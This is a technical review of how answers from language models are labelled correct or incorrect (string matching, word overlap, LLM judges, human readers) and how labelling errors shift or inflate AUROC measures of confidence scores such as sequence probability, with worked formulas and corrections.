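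Most of the rules depend on the question. If the question asks what year the Second World War ended and the reference answer is "Sep 2, 1945", then "1945" is right. If it asks how tall a giraffe can grow and the reference answer is "16-20 feet", then "18 feet" is wrong, because the answer must be a range. If it asks where the Eiffel Tower is and the reference answer is "France", then "Europe" is too vague, though it would be acceptable if the reference answer were "Europe". Equivalence is therefore not symmetric, because an answer may usually add detail to the reference answer but may leave out only detail that the question does not ask for.

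To test the automatic methods on hard cases, Li and colleagues collected 371 *Jeopardy!* responses whose first ruling was later reversed. The final ruling was "right" for 68% of them. Exact match marked every response wrong, so it agreed with 32% of the final rulings. The best classifier reached 40%, and only after the researchers added alternative names from Wikidata, a public database. Marking every response right would have been more accurate than any of these methods. Because the dataset contains only responses that the show's host first misjudged, these figures are a poor guide to ordinary error rates.

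### Two annotation studies from 2023

Kamalloo and colleagues provide a better estimate for ordinary questions. They collected answers from 12 systems to 301 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Ten of the systems looked up passages and gave short answers. The other two were InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions, with and without example questions in its prompt. Two readers labelled the 1,490 distinct answers. They disagreed on 202 (13.6%), and a third reader settled those disagreements.

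InstructGPT without examples scored 12.6% by exact match, but human readers judged 71.4% of its answers correct. The model wrote full sentences, which almost never match a short reference answer exactly. Across all 12 systems, accuracy averaged 24 points higher under the readers' judgments than under exact match. InstructGPT with examples ranked first with the readers, but under exact match it ranked below every system that looked up passages.

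The readers accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. About half of these were the reference answer in other words. Another 21% were for questions with several acceptable answers, and 15% were more or less specific than the reference answer, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". The remaining 14% or so came from ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers. When used as judges, InstructGPT still rejected 149 of the 493, GPT-4 rejected 137 and BEM rejected 217.

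InstructGPT was also too lenient when judging its own long answers. The readers rejected 86 of the answers it gave when prompted without examples, but InstructGPT accepted at least 30 of them. GPT-4 accepted at least nine of the 86. The long answers often added plausible details that nobody could trace to a source.

Wang and colleagues ran a larger study, in which five systems, including GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, answered 3,020 items from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA, a dataset of quiz questions. The researchers labelled all the answers themselves and had a second person label a sample of 500 for each system and dataset. On Natural Questions, the second person's labels matched the researchers' about 96% of the time. String matching gave the same label as the human labellers for 80% to 90% of answers, depending on the system.

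Nearly all of the string-matching errors were right answers marked wrong. For GPT-3.5, string matching put accuracy on Natural Questions at 50.7%, compared with 65.5% for the human readers, and the two disagreed on 15.2% of answers. If x is the share of all answers that string matching wrongly rejected and y the share it wrongly accepted, then x − y = 14.8 and x + y = 15.2, so x is 15.0% and y only 0.2%. (The paper also prints a second set of human scores, in which GPT-3.5 gets 70.3%. That cannot be right, because the accuracies would then differ by 19.6 points while the labels differed on only 15.2% of answers.)

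As a judge, GPT-3.5 agreed with the readers on 94% of the short answers from a system that looked up passages, but on only 70% of Bing Chat's long answers, where it rejected many right ones. Changing the prompt had large effects on agreement. On GPT-4's answers, asking the judge to give reasons lowered agreement from 81% to 64%, while asking it to think step by step raised it to 86%. But on the short answers, the step-by-step prompt lowered agreement from 94% to 90%.

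Both studies had the same OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, judge its own answers to Natural Questions. In Kamalloo and colleagues' study it was too lenient, marking 77.1% of its answers correct when the readers marked 71.4% correct. In Wang and colleagues' study it was too strict, marking 58.8% correct when the readers marked 65.5% correct. The two teams used different prompts and samples and gave their readers different tasks, and it's unclear which of these differences caused the opposite results. The choice of model therefore doesn't by itself determine whether a judge is strict or lenient.

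### Checks of newer judges

These judges are long out of date, and researchers now use much stronger ones. The recent checks come mostly from appendices of papers on other subjects, where researchers labelled a small sample by hand to justify their choice of judge. They cover a wide range of material:

- *Training language models to be warm and empathetic* used GPT-4o to judge factual answers in which the right one could be buried in a lot of other text.
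- *BLUEX v2* (2026) used a model called Sabiá to mark open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, one marking criterion at a time.
- *Beyond Case Law* (2026) concerns questions about statutes, with official answers for reference.
- *AuthTrace* (2026) concerns questions about large collections of writing by a single author.
- *Candidate supply and answer selection* used a DeepSeek model to judge answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions.

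| Study | Judge agrees with human | Humans agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* | 90.2% and 86.0% (two readers) | 95.7% |
| *BLUEX v2* | 89.5% and 87.0% (two readers) | 94.5% |
| *Beyond Case Law* | 88.3% | kappa of 0.88 |
| *AuthTrace* | 82% | one reader only |
| *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* | 96.8% | one reader only |

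In the first two studies, the judge disagreed with a human about two to three times as often as the humans disagreed with each other. That is good for a program that can label thousands of answers in an hour, but 10% to 14% of its labels still differ from a given human's. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) also reports strong agreement between a judge and the majority vote of three students, who supplied 10,800 labels in total.

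Raw agreement looks better than it should when most labels are the same. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa adjusts raw agreement for chance agreement, which is how often two readers would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. The two human reviewers in *BLUEX v2* agreed on 94.5% of labels with a kappa of 0.82, which implies a chance agreement of about 69%. The judge's agreement rates of 89.5% and 87.0% correspond to kappas of 0.69 and 0.64. In the study of warm models, where chance agreement was closer to 50%, an agreement rate of 90.2% corresponds to a kappa of 0.81.

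The errors also go in different directions. Sabiá mostly erred by accepting answers that the reviewers rejected. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* mostly erred by rejecting right answers, often ones that were consistent with the official answer but less specific. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. As a result, it put accuracy at 62.1%, while the readers put it at 72.0%, and it rejected about one in seven of the answers they found right. *AuthTrace* attributes most of its disagreements to partly right answers, on which readers could also reasonably differ.

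The most encouraging figure comes from the August 2026 check on Humanity's Last Exam, where the judge agreed with a human on 120 of 124 answers. It also labelled 195 of 200 constructed test pairs correctly. Hard questions aren't necessarily hard to grade, because the judge doesn't have to solve them. But one of the paper's authors did all the human labelling and excluded three other answers as too ambiguous. With a sample of only 124, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 8%.

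These checks suggest that a few per cent of labels are wrong for short, definite answers, and 10% or more where answers can be partly right. A stronger judge might not remove the errors in the second group, because readers don't always agree on what the label should be.

### What an equivalence test cannot settle

Even a perfect judge of equivalence would mislabel answers when the reference answer is wrong. Natural Questions gives "K'iche'" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, which Kamalloo and colleagues correct to "Mestizos". A model that answers "Mestizos" is right, but any method that sticks to the reference answer will mark it wrong. This includes an LLM judge instructed to follow the reference answer rather than supply its own. In Kamalloo and colleagues' study, LLM judges did little better than exact match on such cases.

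Incomplete reference answers cause the same problem more often. The United States Postal Service is a correct example of a US government monopoly, but the dataset doesn't list it. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* points out that averaging the verdicts of several judges doesn't help. The judges all use the same incomplete list, so they all give low scores to the answers it omits.

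The right answers to some questions change over time. The date of a television series' next episode changes every week, and a dataset from 2018 cannot list a championship that a team won in 2022. Wang and colleagues removed such questions, along with some whose reference answers were plainly faulty. They removed 590 of 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, about one in six, but only 62 of 2,000 from TriviaQA.

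Other questions have more than one reading. InstructGPT answered "Jack Nicholson" when asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975. Kamalloo and colleagues count this as an error because he received the award in 1976. But the award was for a 1975 film, so the answer is right on another common reading. Kamalloo and colleagues' readers disagreed mostly on questions that were ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date.

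A model can respond to an ambiguous question by giving several answers, each with its own interpretation. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, train models to do this. When a question has several reference answers, they score the model by recall, the share of those answers that it covers. When there is only one, they score it by precision, the share of the model's answers that match the reference. For example, one passage in their data describes a succession of rulers of Silesia, and the question "What other state ruled it?" has three valid answers, so a model that gives only one of them has a recall of 1/3.

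Precision is also a sensible way to score a hedged answer to a clear question. If a model says that Amnesia came out on "8 September 2010 or 8 September 2011", one of its two answers is right, so its precision is one half. The common labelling methods mark the whole answer either right or wrong. Exact match rejects it, a search for the reference answer within it accepts it, and a judge that accepts any partly right answer should accept it too. A study that uses a lenient rule will therefore reward a model for listing candidates. Li and colleagues' rules are stricter, and reject "beetle and formicidae" where the dataset has "beetle".

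Incomplete answers pose a similar problem. *FINSKILLOPS* (2026), which tests answers about company filings, labels an answer "partial" if it contradicts nothing but leaves out essential points. Computing an AUROC requires counting these answers as right or wrong, or excluding them.

A refusal such as "I don't know" makes no claim about the question that could be false. Wang and colleagues recorded refusals as answers, and a reply that never gives the reference answer will count as wrong. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask the model to use one fixed phrase if the question is ambiguous or lacks information, and another if the question is clear but beyond its abilities. A program finds the refusals by looking for these phrases, and only the remaining answers go to an LLM judge. A stock refusal can have a very high sequence probability, so if refusals count as errors,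 a model that declines to answer can look confidently wrong.

### What researchers do in practice

Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation, all from the main archive of computational linguistics and published between 2020 and March 2026. Some papers used several labelling methods:

| Labelling method | Papers |
|---|---|
| LLM judge | 26 |
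| Word overlap, such as ROUGE-L | 19 |
| Exact or approximate string match | 14 |
| Semantic similarity | 11 |
| Not identifiable | 7 |
| Human labels | 6 |

Ilia and Aziz count the other 61 papers (91%) as using automatic labels. Only 14 of these (23%) compared the labels with human ones. The 61 include the seven papers whose method Ilia and Aziz could not identify, and without those the share rises only to 26%.

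Papers that name the same method often apply it differently. Those in the survey use ROUGE thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With ROUGE-L, the true sentence about Amnesia and the false date would both count as right at 0.3, only the false date would at 0.5, and neither would at 0.7. The LLM judges include GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and small open models, and their prompts vary.

Many researchers rely on someone else's check of their labelling method. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use Llama 3 70B to label answers in ten tasks, including question answering, translation, summarisation and mathematics. They cite Santilli and colleagues, who found LLM judges the most reliable of the methods they compared. Ilia and Aziz call it a gamble to apply such a choice in a new setting, and the checks above support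 them, since agreement and even the direction of the errors changed with the material and the prompt. Ilia and Aziz needed only 100 human labels for each combination of model and dataset to tell good labelling methods from bad ones.

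## What wrong labels do to the measured link

Common labelling methods mislabel from a few per cent to a third or more of answers. The effect on the measured AUROC depends on how many answers are mislabelled and which ones. Errors unrelated to the confidence score pull its AUROC towards 0.5, but errors correlated with the score can push it up or down. A useless score can then get a higher AUROC than a good one.

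### Errors unrelated to the score

A study's AUROC is the chance that an answer labelled right scores higher than an answer labelled wrong. Let a be the share of "right" labels that are true, b the share of "wrong" labels that are true, and A the true AUROC. A random pair, with one answer from each group, is then one of four kinds:

| Answer labelled right | Answer labelled wrong | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
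|---|---|---|---|
| really right | really wrong | ab | A |
| really right | really right | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |
| really wrong | really wrong | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
| really wrong | really right | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 1 − A |

The last column assumes that the errors are independent of the score. Among the answers that are really right, those with a wrong label must have the same spread of scores as the rest, and likewise among the answers that are really wrong. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives the formula that Santilli and colleagues derive:

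measured AUROC = A × ab + 0.5 × [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] + (1 − A) × (1 − a)(1 − b)

The four shares add up to one, so subtracting 0.5 from both sides leaves

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (A − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

Label errors therefore shrink the distance from 0.5 by a fixed factor. Santilli and colleagues call a and b the true positive rate and the true negative rate. Those names usually refer to something else, namely the share of right answers that get the label "right" and the share of wrong answers that get the label "wrong". The difference matters because a and b also depend on how many answers are right. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.80 and a labelling method gets a random 10% of labels wrong:

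| Answers that are really right | a | b | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 80% | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

In the last row, two thirds of the "wrong" labels belong to right answers, because there are so many right answers to mislabel. Accuracy that high is not unusual. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, the chat-trained models got 92% to 96% of SQuAD's answerable questions right. That paper also gives a simpler formula for random errors, A × (1 − 2p) + p, where p is the share of labels flipped. The formula assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and it matches the first row of the table but not the other two.

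Errors in one direction have a similar effect. For the overly strict judge of legal answers in *Beyond Case Law*, a is about 0.99 and b about 0.72, so a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.71 if the errors were independent of the score. Although this judge agrees with human readers on 88% of answers, its errors would remove nearly a third of the AUROC's margin above chance (0.50).

Because the factor doesn't involve the score, two scores for the same answers keep their order, apart from chance variation in the sample, but two models may not. If a weak model gets half its answers right and a strong one 95%, and both have a true AUROC of 0.80, the table gives a measured AUROC of 0.74 for the weak model and 0.59 for the strong one. Someone comparing these values could easily conclude that the strong model's probabilities are less informative, when the models differ only in accuracy.

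### Errors that follow the score

Suppose half the answers in a study are right, half are short, and length is unrelated to correctness. The labelling method marks every wrong answer wrong, but also marks the long right answers wrong. All the answers labelled right are then short, while two thirds of those labelled wrong are long. If a score gives every short answer the same value and every long answer a lower one, each answer labelled right scores higher than those two thirds and ties with the rest. Ties count as half, so the measured AUROC is 2/3 + 1/6, or about 0.83, although the true AUROC is 0.5.

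A better score might ignore length and have a true AUROC of 0.80. The labelling errors are independent of this score, with a = 1 and b = 2/3, so its measured AUROC is 0.70, which is lower than the useless score's measured AUROC.

Answer length influences both the confidence score and the labelling method's errors. Because of this shared bias, the errors raise the score's measured performance without making it any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Sequence probability is open to this bias because it tends to be lower for longer answers.

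Word-overlap labels supply the other half of the problem. If an answer of n words contains the whole reference answer of r words in the same order, its ROUGE-L score is 2r / (n + r). It passes a threshold t only if

n ≤ r × (2/t − 1)

When the reference answer is one word, any answer longer than five words counts as wrong at the common threshold of 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of methods for detecting false answers, gives the example "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", with the reference answer "1813". The sentence has twelve words and scores 0.15, so it counts as wrong.

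The bias can also run the other way. *Addressing Pitfalls* found that standard programs for two other overlap measures return zero for short texts. ROUGE-2 is zero if either the answer or the reference has fewer than two words, and BLEU is zero if either has fewer than four. Most reference answers in the paper's datasets have only one or two words, so many right answers were bound to be marked wrong.

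Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words, like length, may bias both the model's probability and the correctness label. An unusual wording of a right answer has a low probability and shares fewer words with the reference answer, so string matching is more likely to reject it. An LLM judge may avoid this bias but introduce another if it tends to make the same errors as the model.

Shared bias can also create a link within a single question. For example, a model might give ten right answers to a question, some short and some long, and the labelling method might reject the long ones. The question should drop out of the within-question comparison because it has no wrong answers, but the biased labels keep it in and make the shorter, more probable answers look more correct.

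Two judges with the same accuracy can distort the measured link by very different amounts. Say a score perfectly separates 50 right answers from 50 wrong ones, and a judge mislabels ten of the right answers as wrong. The judge is 90% accurate whichever ten it mislabels. If they are the ten with the lowest scores, every answer still labelled right outscores every answer labelled wrong, and the AUROC stays at 1. If they are the ten with the highest scores, they outscore all 40 answers still labelled right. That puts 400 of the 2,400 pairs in the wrong order, and the AUROC falls to 0.83.

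*Addressing Pitfalls* also offers a formula for biased labels, which combines the AUROC among correctly labelled answers with the AUROC among mislabelled ones. It assumes that a correctly labelled answer is equally likely to score above or below a mislabelled one. That holds for random errors, but not for a bias that correlates with the score. In the length example, this comparison is between a short right answer and a long right answer, and the short one always scores higher. The formula would therefore leave out much of the inflation.

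### Relabelling the same answers

Santilli and colleagues measured these effects in real data by keeping the answers and scores fixed and changing only the labels. They compared eight confidence scores, including sequence probability and perplexity, across seven labelling methods, four chat models of about seven billion parameters each and four question datasets. Their prompt asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", so the models could add words that a short reference answer doesn't have.

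Changing the labels changed both the scores' measured performance and their ranking. The results changed the most for sequence probability, perplexity and probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict correctness from a model's internal activity. Santilli and colleagues also included two deliberately crude scores, the number of tokens and the number of characters in an answer. These were competitive with the serious methods under most word-overlap and embedding labels, but ranked last when an LLM judge supplied the labels.

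As a check on which labels to believe, four people rated each of 450 answers from one of the models, Qwen2.5 7B. They judged only whether the answer meant the same as the reference answer. An LLM judge and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent, agreed best with these ratings. A version of ROUGE-L that requires the whole reference answer to appear in order, but ignores everything else in the answer, came third. These three methods also ranked the confidence scores in more similar orders than the other methods did.

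Length is a convincing explanation because several confidence scores correlated with it, and ordinary ROUGE-L gave lower values to longer answers even among those on which all four raters agreed. The third method doesn't penalize extra words, but it accepts a list of guesses that includes the right one. Santilli and colleagues recommend using LLM judges and checking them against human labels for each new task. They also warn against using the same model to judge the answers and compute the confidence score.

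*The Illusion of Progress* contains the most dramatic figures. It compares ROUGE-L labels at a threshold of 0.3 with those of GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, as judge. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered questions from three datasets, including NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions without the source passages. The prompt asked for answers "as briefly as possible" and gave no examples:

| Model, dataset and score | AUROC with ROUGE-L labels | AUROC with judge's labels |
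|---|---|---|
| Mistral, NQ-Open, perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open, answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Llama, NQ-Open, perplexity | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Llama, TriviaQA, perplexity | 0.733 | 0.789 |

The paper describes the first row as a drop of 45.9%, but this comes from dividing the difference by the lower AUROC. Dividing by the higher one, as is usual for a drop, gives 31%. Neither percentage is very informative, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. Perplexity's margin above 0.5 falls from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters of its apparent value.

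Random errors can't explain that row. ROUGE-L marked only 7.8% of Mistral's answers right, while the judge marked 39.0% right. If the judge's labels were true and ROUGE-L's errors were independent of perplexity, the factor a + b − 1 would be at most 0.66, and using ROUGE-L labels would have lowered the AUROC from 0.584 to about 0.56 or less. Instead, the AUROC rose to 0.852, so the errors must have been correlated with perplexity or something closely tied to it.

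The result was different for Llama's answers to TriviaQA, of which ROUGE-L marked 58.8% right and the judge 71.1%. By the same calculation, independent errors would lower the AUROC from 0.789 to about 0.70, close to the measured 0.733. So word-overlap labels don't always inflate a score. They distorted it far more for a model that ignored the request for brevity than for one whose answers resembled the reference answers.

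Showing Mistral five example questions with short answers narrowed the gap on NQ-Open, but perplexity's AUROC still fell from 0.804 to 0.632. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers adds length but no facts, yet one repetition raised the AUROC under ROUGE-L labels from 0.852 to 0.935.

It is unclear, though, whether Mistral's AUROC of 0.852 means that the answers ROUGE-L accepted tended to have lower perplexity or higher. None of the 216 AUROCs in the paper's two full tables is below 0.5, even though several scores carry almost no information, which suggests that the researchers reversed any score that did worse than chance. Mistral's perplexity also tended to fall as its answers grew longer (a correlation of −0.42), so a labelling method that rejects long answers should have made low perplexity look like a sign of error. If the 0.852 comes from a reversed score, the answers ROUGE-L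 rejected tended to have higher length-normalised probability than those it accepted. The table is strong evidence that labels can change an AUROC a lot, but it is weak evidence about how well length-normalised probability works for this model.

The paper's human check was also limited to answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. Three people rated 200 such answers by Mistral to NQ-Open questions, and the judge matched their verdicts much better than ROUGE-L did. This shows that the judge is more reliable when the two disagree, but the error rates on these answers can't be used to estimate those on ordinary answers.

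Even with the judge's labels, length still helped somewhat to predict whether an answer was right. Mistral's wrong answers tended to be longer, and length alone beat perplexity on NQ-Open. Santilli and colleagues found that length ranked last with their judge's labels, but they asked every model for one full sentence, which may have reduced the variation that makes length informative. If models pad their answers when they don't know, removing every effect of length from a score would remove some evidence of errors along with the bias.

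### Choosing the labels and choosing the judge

A researcher who can choose among labelling methods can also choose the one that favours a new confidence score. *Addressing Pitfalls* measured how much this helps. It compared 14 scores on several combinations of models and question datasets, and counted how often each score was among the best three. The starting point was an average over several LLM judges. The researchers then picked, for each score, whichever labelling method and threshold suited it best:

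| Score | In the top three with averaged judges | In the top three with favourable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the greedy answer | 38% | 69% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |

A score that ranked at random would be in the top three 21% of the time. With averaged judges, perplexity was in the top three less often than that, and the log-probability of the greedy answer was there more often. With labels chosen to favour it, either score could look like a leading method. The test was deliberately adversarial and doesn't show that anyone has selected labels this way. But the thresholds in published papers differ enough to allow it, and a researcher could do it unintentionally by trying a few thresholds and keeping the one that gave sensible-looking results.

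LLM judges have fewer settings to choose, but they still require a prompt, a model and a temperature. *Addressing Pitfalls* collected 14 judgments per answer for selected models and datasets, using Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 as judges with different prompts. The AUROC of a given score varied across judges with a standard deviation of up to 0.04, which is as large as many of the differences that papers report between scores.

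The proposed remedy is to compute the AUROC separately with each judge's labels and average the results. Averaging over four judges halves the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduces it little further. All the judging in the paper cost roughly $40.

The halving was bound to happen, because the researchers drew judges at random with replacement from their set of 14, and the standard deviation of an average of four such draws is always half that of a single draw. The calculation measures how much the average depends on which judges are in it, not how far it is from the truth. Errors that all the judges share, such as those caused by an incomplete reference answer, stay in the average.

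Averaging AUROCs from several judges doesn't correct the bias towards 0.5 either. Suppose three judges each get 10% of labels wrong, their errors are independent of each other and of the score, and half the answers are right. A true AUROC of 0.80 comes out as 0.74 with each judge, so the average is also 0.74. A majority vote on each label is wrong only when at least two judges err, which happens for 2.8% of answers, so the AUROC rises to 0.78. Voting first is therefore better for estimating the true link. The separate AUROCs are still useful because their spread shows how much the result depends on the judge.

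### Human labels as the standard

Without human labels for the model's answers, a study can show that two labelling methods disagree but not how far either is from the truth. In October 2026, Ilia and Aziz published an experiment that uses human labels as the standard throughout. Two Llama models and two Qwen models answered 100 questions from TriviaQA, 100 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA and 100 unambiguous ones from AmbigQA. Each of the 12 combinations of model and question set had about 100 greedy answers. One of the two researchers labelled every answer. The other independently labelled two of the 12 combinations, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.88 for TriviaQA and 0.75 for the ambiguous questions.

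They then ranked seven confidence scores by AUROC, first with the human labels and again with each automatic method. They sorted the automatic methods into good, medium and bad by how well these identified the answers that the human had accepted. Averaging their results over the 12 settings gives these changes in AUROC:

| Score's rank under human labels | Good labels | Medium labels | Bad labels |
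|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| Fourth | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| Last | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.12 |

(One setting had no medium labelling methods, so the middle column averages 11.)

Wrong labels lowered the AUROC of the best scores most, and bad labels narrowed the gap between the best and worst scores. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the best score was the confidence that the model stated when asked. Its AUROC was 0.92 with human labels, but on average 0.11 lower with good automatic labels and 0.22 lower with medium ones.

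Two statistical effects explain part of this pattern. Random errors remove a fixed fraction of the distance from 0.5, so a score at 0.92 falls further than one at 0.55. Picking the best of seven scores on 100 answers also tends to favor one that was lucky with those particular labels, and some of that luck disappears with any new set of labels. But neither effect can account for large gains by the weakest scores, which are a sign of shared bias. For Qwen 7B on TriviaQA, the entropy of the sampled answers came last with human labels, at 0.67, and rose by 0.29 on average with bad ones.

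The experiment is especially valuable here because two of the seven scores are the log-probability of the answer and its length-normalised version. The paper's main tables report the AUROCs of the first, fourth and last scores in each setting. Where a log-probability score was none of these, its AUROC must lie between those of the last score and the first, and the table below gives that range:

| Questions | Model | Log-probability | Length-normalised log-probability |
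|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 8B | 0.69 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.92 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3B | 0.88 | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen 7B | 0.67 to 0.82 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen 0.5B | 0.49 to 0.73 | 0.56 |
| AmbigQA, clear | Llama 8B | 0.58 to 0.78 | 0.58 to 0.78 |
| AmbigQA, clear | Llama 3B | 0.59 to 0.79 | 0.79 |
| AmbigQA, clear | Qwen 7B | 0.58 to 0.84 | 0.58 to 0.84 |
| AmbigQA, clear | Qwen 0.5B | 0.61 | 0.66 |
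| AmbigQA, ambiguous | Llama 8B | 0.52 to 0.79 | 0.52 to 0.79 |
| AmbigQA, ambiguous | Llama 3B | 0.55 to 0.70 | 0.66 |
| AmbigQA, ambiguous | Qwen 7B | 0.57 to 0.68 | 0.65 |
| AmbigQA, ambiguous | Qwen 0.5B | 0.50 to 0.71 | 0.60 |

All nine exact figures are above 0.5. Plain log-probability came first in one setting and the normalised version in two, and neither came last in any. So probability is still linked to correctness when a person supplies the labels, at least for these fairly small models and short factual questions.

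Each figure is imprecise, though, because each setting has only about 100 answers. If half the answers are right, a standard approximation gives a 95% margin of about 0.07 either way for an AUROC of 0.88, 0.09 for 0.79 and 0.11 for 0.60. The margins are wider if few answers are right, as may well be the case for the smallest model. With 20 right answers out of 100, an AUROC of 0.60 has a margin of about 0.14. The figures of 0.56, 0.60 and 0.61 are therefore compatible with no link. Only one setting has exact figures for both scores, 0.61 and 0.66, and the gap between them is too small to show reliably whether dividing by length helps.

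Bad labels inflated these scores in eight of the nine cases with exact figures. The largest increase was for the smallest model on TriviaQA, where the score for normalised log-probability rose by 0.32 from 0.56 with human labels. Good labels raised some scores and lowered others, but never by more than 0.09. An earlier result that relied on poor word-overlap labels may therefore overstate the link considerably, while one that used a good judge is more likely to be off by a few points in either direction.

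A judge's overall quality was only a rough guide to whether it ranked the confidence scores correctly. Even methods that agreed well with the human labels differed in how closely they reproduced the human ranking. For Llama 8B on TriviaQA, GPT-5.4 mini, Llama 8B itself and ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1 were among the best labelling methods and about equally accurate. Ilia and Aziz's plots suggest that GPT-5.4 mini's errors may have lowered the measured performance of sequence probability more than ROUGE-L's did. This comparison rests on a handful of errors among 100 answers, so it is no reason to prefer ROUGE-L. But it is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, in which ten errors lowered the measured link by either nothing or 0.17, depending on where they fell.

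### Checking and correcting the labels

Ilia and Aziz conclude that researchers should check a judge within the evaluation where they will use it. This means labelling a sample of answers by hand, computing each confidence score's AUROC with the human labels and again with the judge's, and comparing the two. Researchers need this check even if the judge's accuracy is high. It has to cover every confidence score being compared, because the judge's errors can distort the AUROC of some scores and not others.

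With 100 human-labeled answers, you can detect labeling errors that move an AUROC by 0.2 or 0.3, but you can't confirm that a judge's labels give an AUROC accurate to within 0.03. The difference between the AUROCs from human and judge labels is somewhat more precise than their separate margins of error suggest, because both use the same answers and differ only where the labels do. Still, halving the margin of error takes four times as many human labels.

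The human sample can also correct the result. If the errors are independent of the score, rearranging the formula for random errors gives

true AUROC = 0.5 + (measured AUROC − 0.5) / (a + b − 1)

Suppose a score has a measured AUROC of 0.70. People check 100 of the judge's "right" labels and find 95 correct, then check 100 of its "wrong" labels and find 80 correct. The factor is 0.75, and the corrected AUROC is 0.77. Because the 95% and 80% come from samples, the factor could plausibly be between 0.66 and 0.84, which puts the corrected AUROC between about 0.74 and 0.80. This range does not include the uncertainty in the measured 0.70.

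The same correction can produce nonsense when the labels are biased. For Mistral's perplexity on NQ-Open, the measured AUROC with ROUGE-L labels was 0.852. If the judge was right, the factor was at most 0.66, so the corrected AUROC would be at least 1.03, which is impossible. That result is at least recognizable as an error, but in the length example the correction would turn the useless score's 0.83 into a perfect 1.00.

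A better correction lets the error rate vary with the score. It divides the answers into bands by score and uses the human sample to estimate, for each band and each verdict, the share of answers that are really right. Each answer then counts as partly right and partly wrong in those proportions. In the length example, the short answers labeled "right" are all right, the short ones labeled "wrong" are all wrong, and half of the long ones are right. After the correction, the right answers and the wrong answers are each split evenly between short and long, so the AUROC is 0.5, as it should be.

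The human labels are more useful if people check the answers on which the judge is most likely to be wrong. glide-py's *Uncertainty scores available*, part of the documentation of a statistical software package, gives an example with 2,200 judge labels and a limit of 200 human ones. It uses most of the human labels on answers where the judge's verdict is least certain, an approach called active statistical inference. The checked answers are then not typical, so the calculation must weight each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. An answer with a one-in-ten chance, for example, counts ten times.

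This approach has a particular weakness in research on sequence probability. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model will mark the wrong answer correct with high confidence, so humans will check few of the errors that make the model's confidence look justified. Every answer therefore needs some chance of being checked, and the rare checks on confident verdicts get large weights, which makes the estimate noisier.

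*Trust or Escalate* (2025) uses judges that compare two answers and say which is better. It accepts a verdict only when the judge's confidence passes a threshold, set to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with humans. If the same method were used to label answers as right or wrong, the answers below the threshold would have to go to people or a better judge. Dropping them would leave mostly clear-cut answers, on which the answering model's confidence may also be a better predictor of correctness. A guarantee of, say, 90% agreement also limits only the number of wrong labels, and whether a label is wrong could still depend on the answering model's confidence.

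Combining human and judge labels helps only if the judge is accurate enough. The simplest combined estimate of a model's accuracy is the share of answers the judge accepts plus the average difference between human and judge labels (human minus judge) on the sample that both labelled. With the numbers from the glide-py example, 200 human labels alone give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points if the sample is random and the model is right half the time. Adding 2,200 labels from a judge that errs on 10% of answers, equally in both directions, cuts the margin to about 5 points. If the judge errs on 30%, the margin grows to about 8 points, which is worse than using the human labels alone.

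Correcting an AUROC takes more human labels than correcting an accuracy, especially when the correction varies by score. With five score bands and two verdicts there are ten groups, so 200 labels split evenly give each group 20, and a share estimated from 20 labels can easily be off by 20 percentage points. If a study has only a few hundred answers, labeling them all by hand is simpler and safer.

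## Benchmarks that compare answers to different questions

Early results for large language models were discouraging. Ren and colleagues cited studies in which sequence probability failed to rank free-form outputs by quality, and their own 2023 experiment suggested the same. They sampled four answers to each TruthfulQA question, used a score to pick one, and computed that score's AUROC over the picked answers. GPT-judge, a version of GPT-3 trained on human verdicts, labeled the answers. It predicts people's judgments of truthfulness with 90% to 95% accuracy.

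| Model | Sequence probability | Length-normalised probability | Probability of "Yes" when asked if the answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 0.398 | 0.501 | 0.738 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 0.405 | 0.421 | 0.485 |

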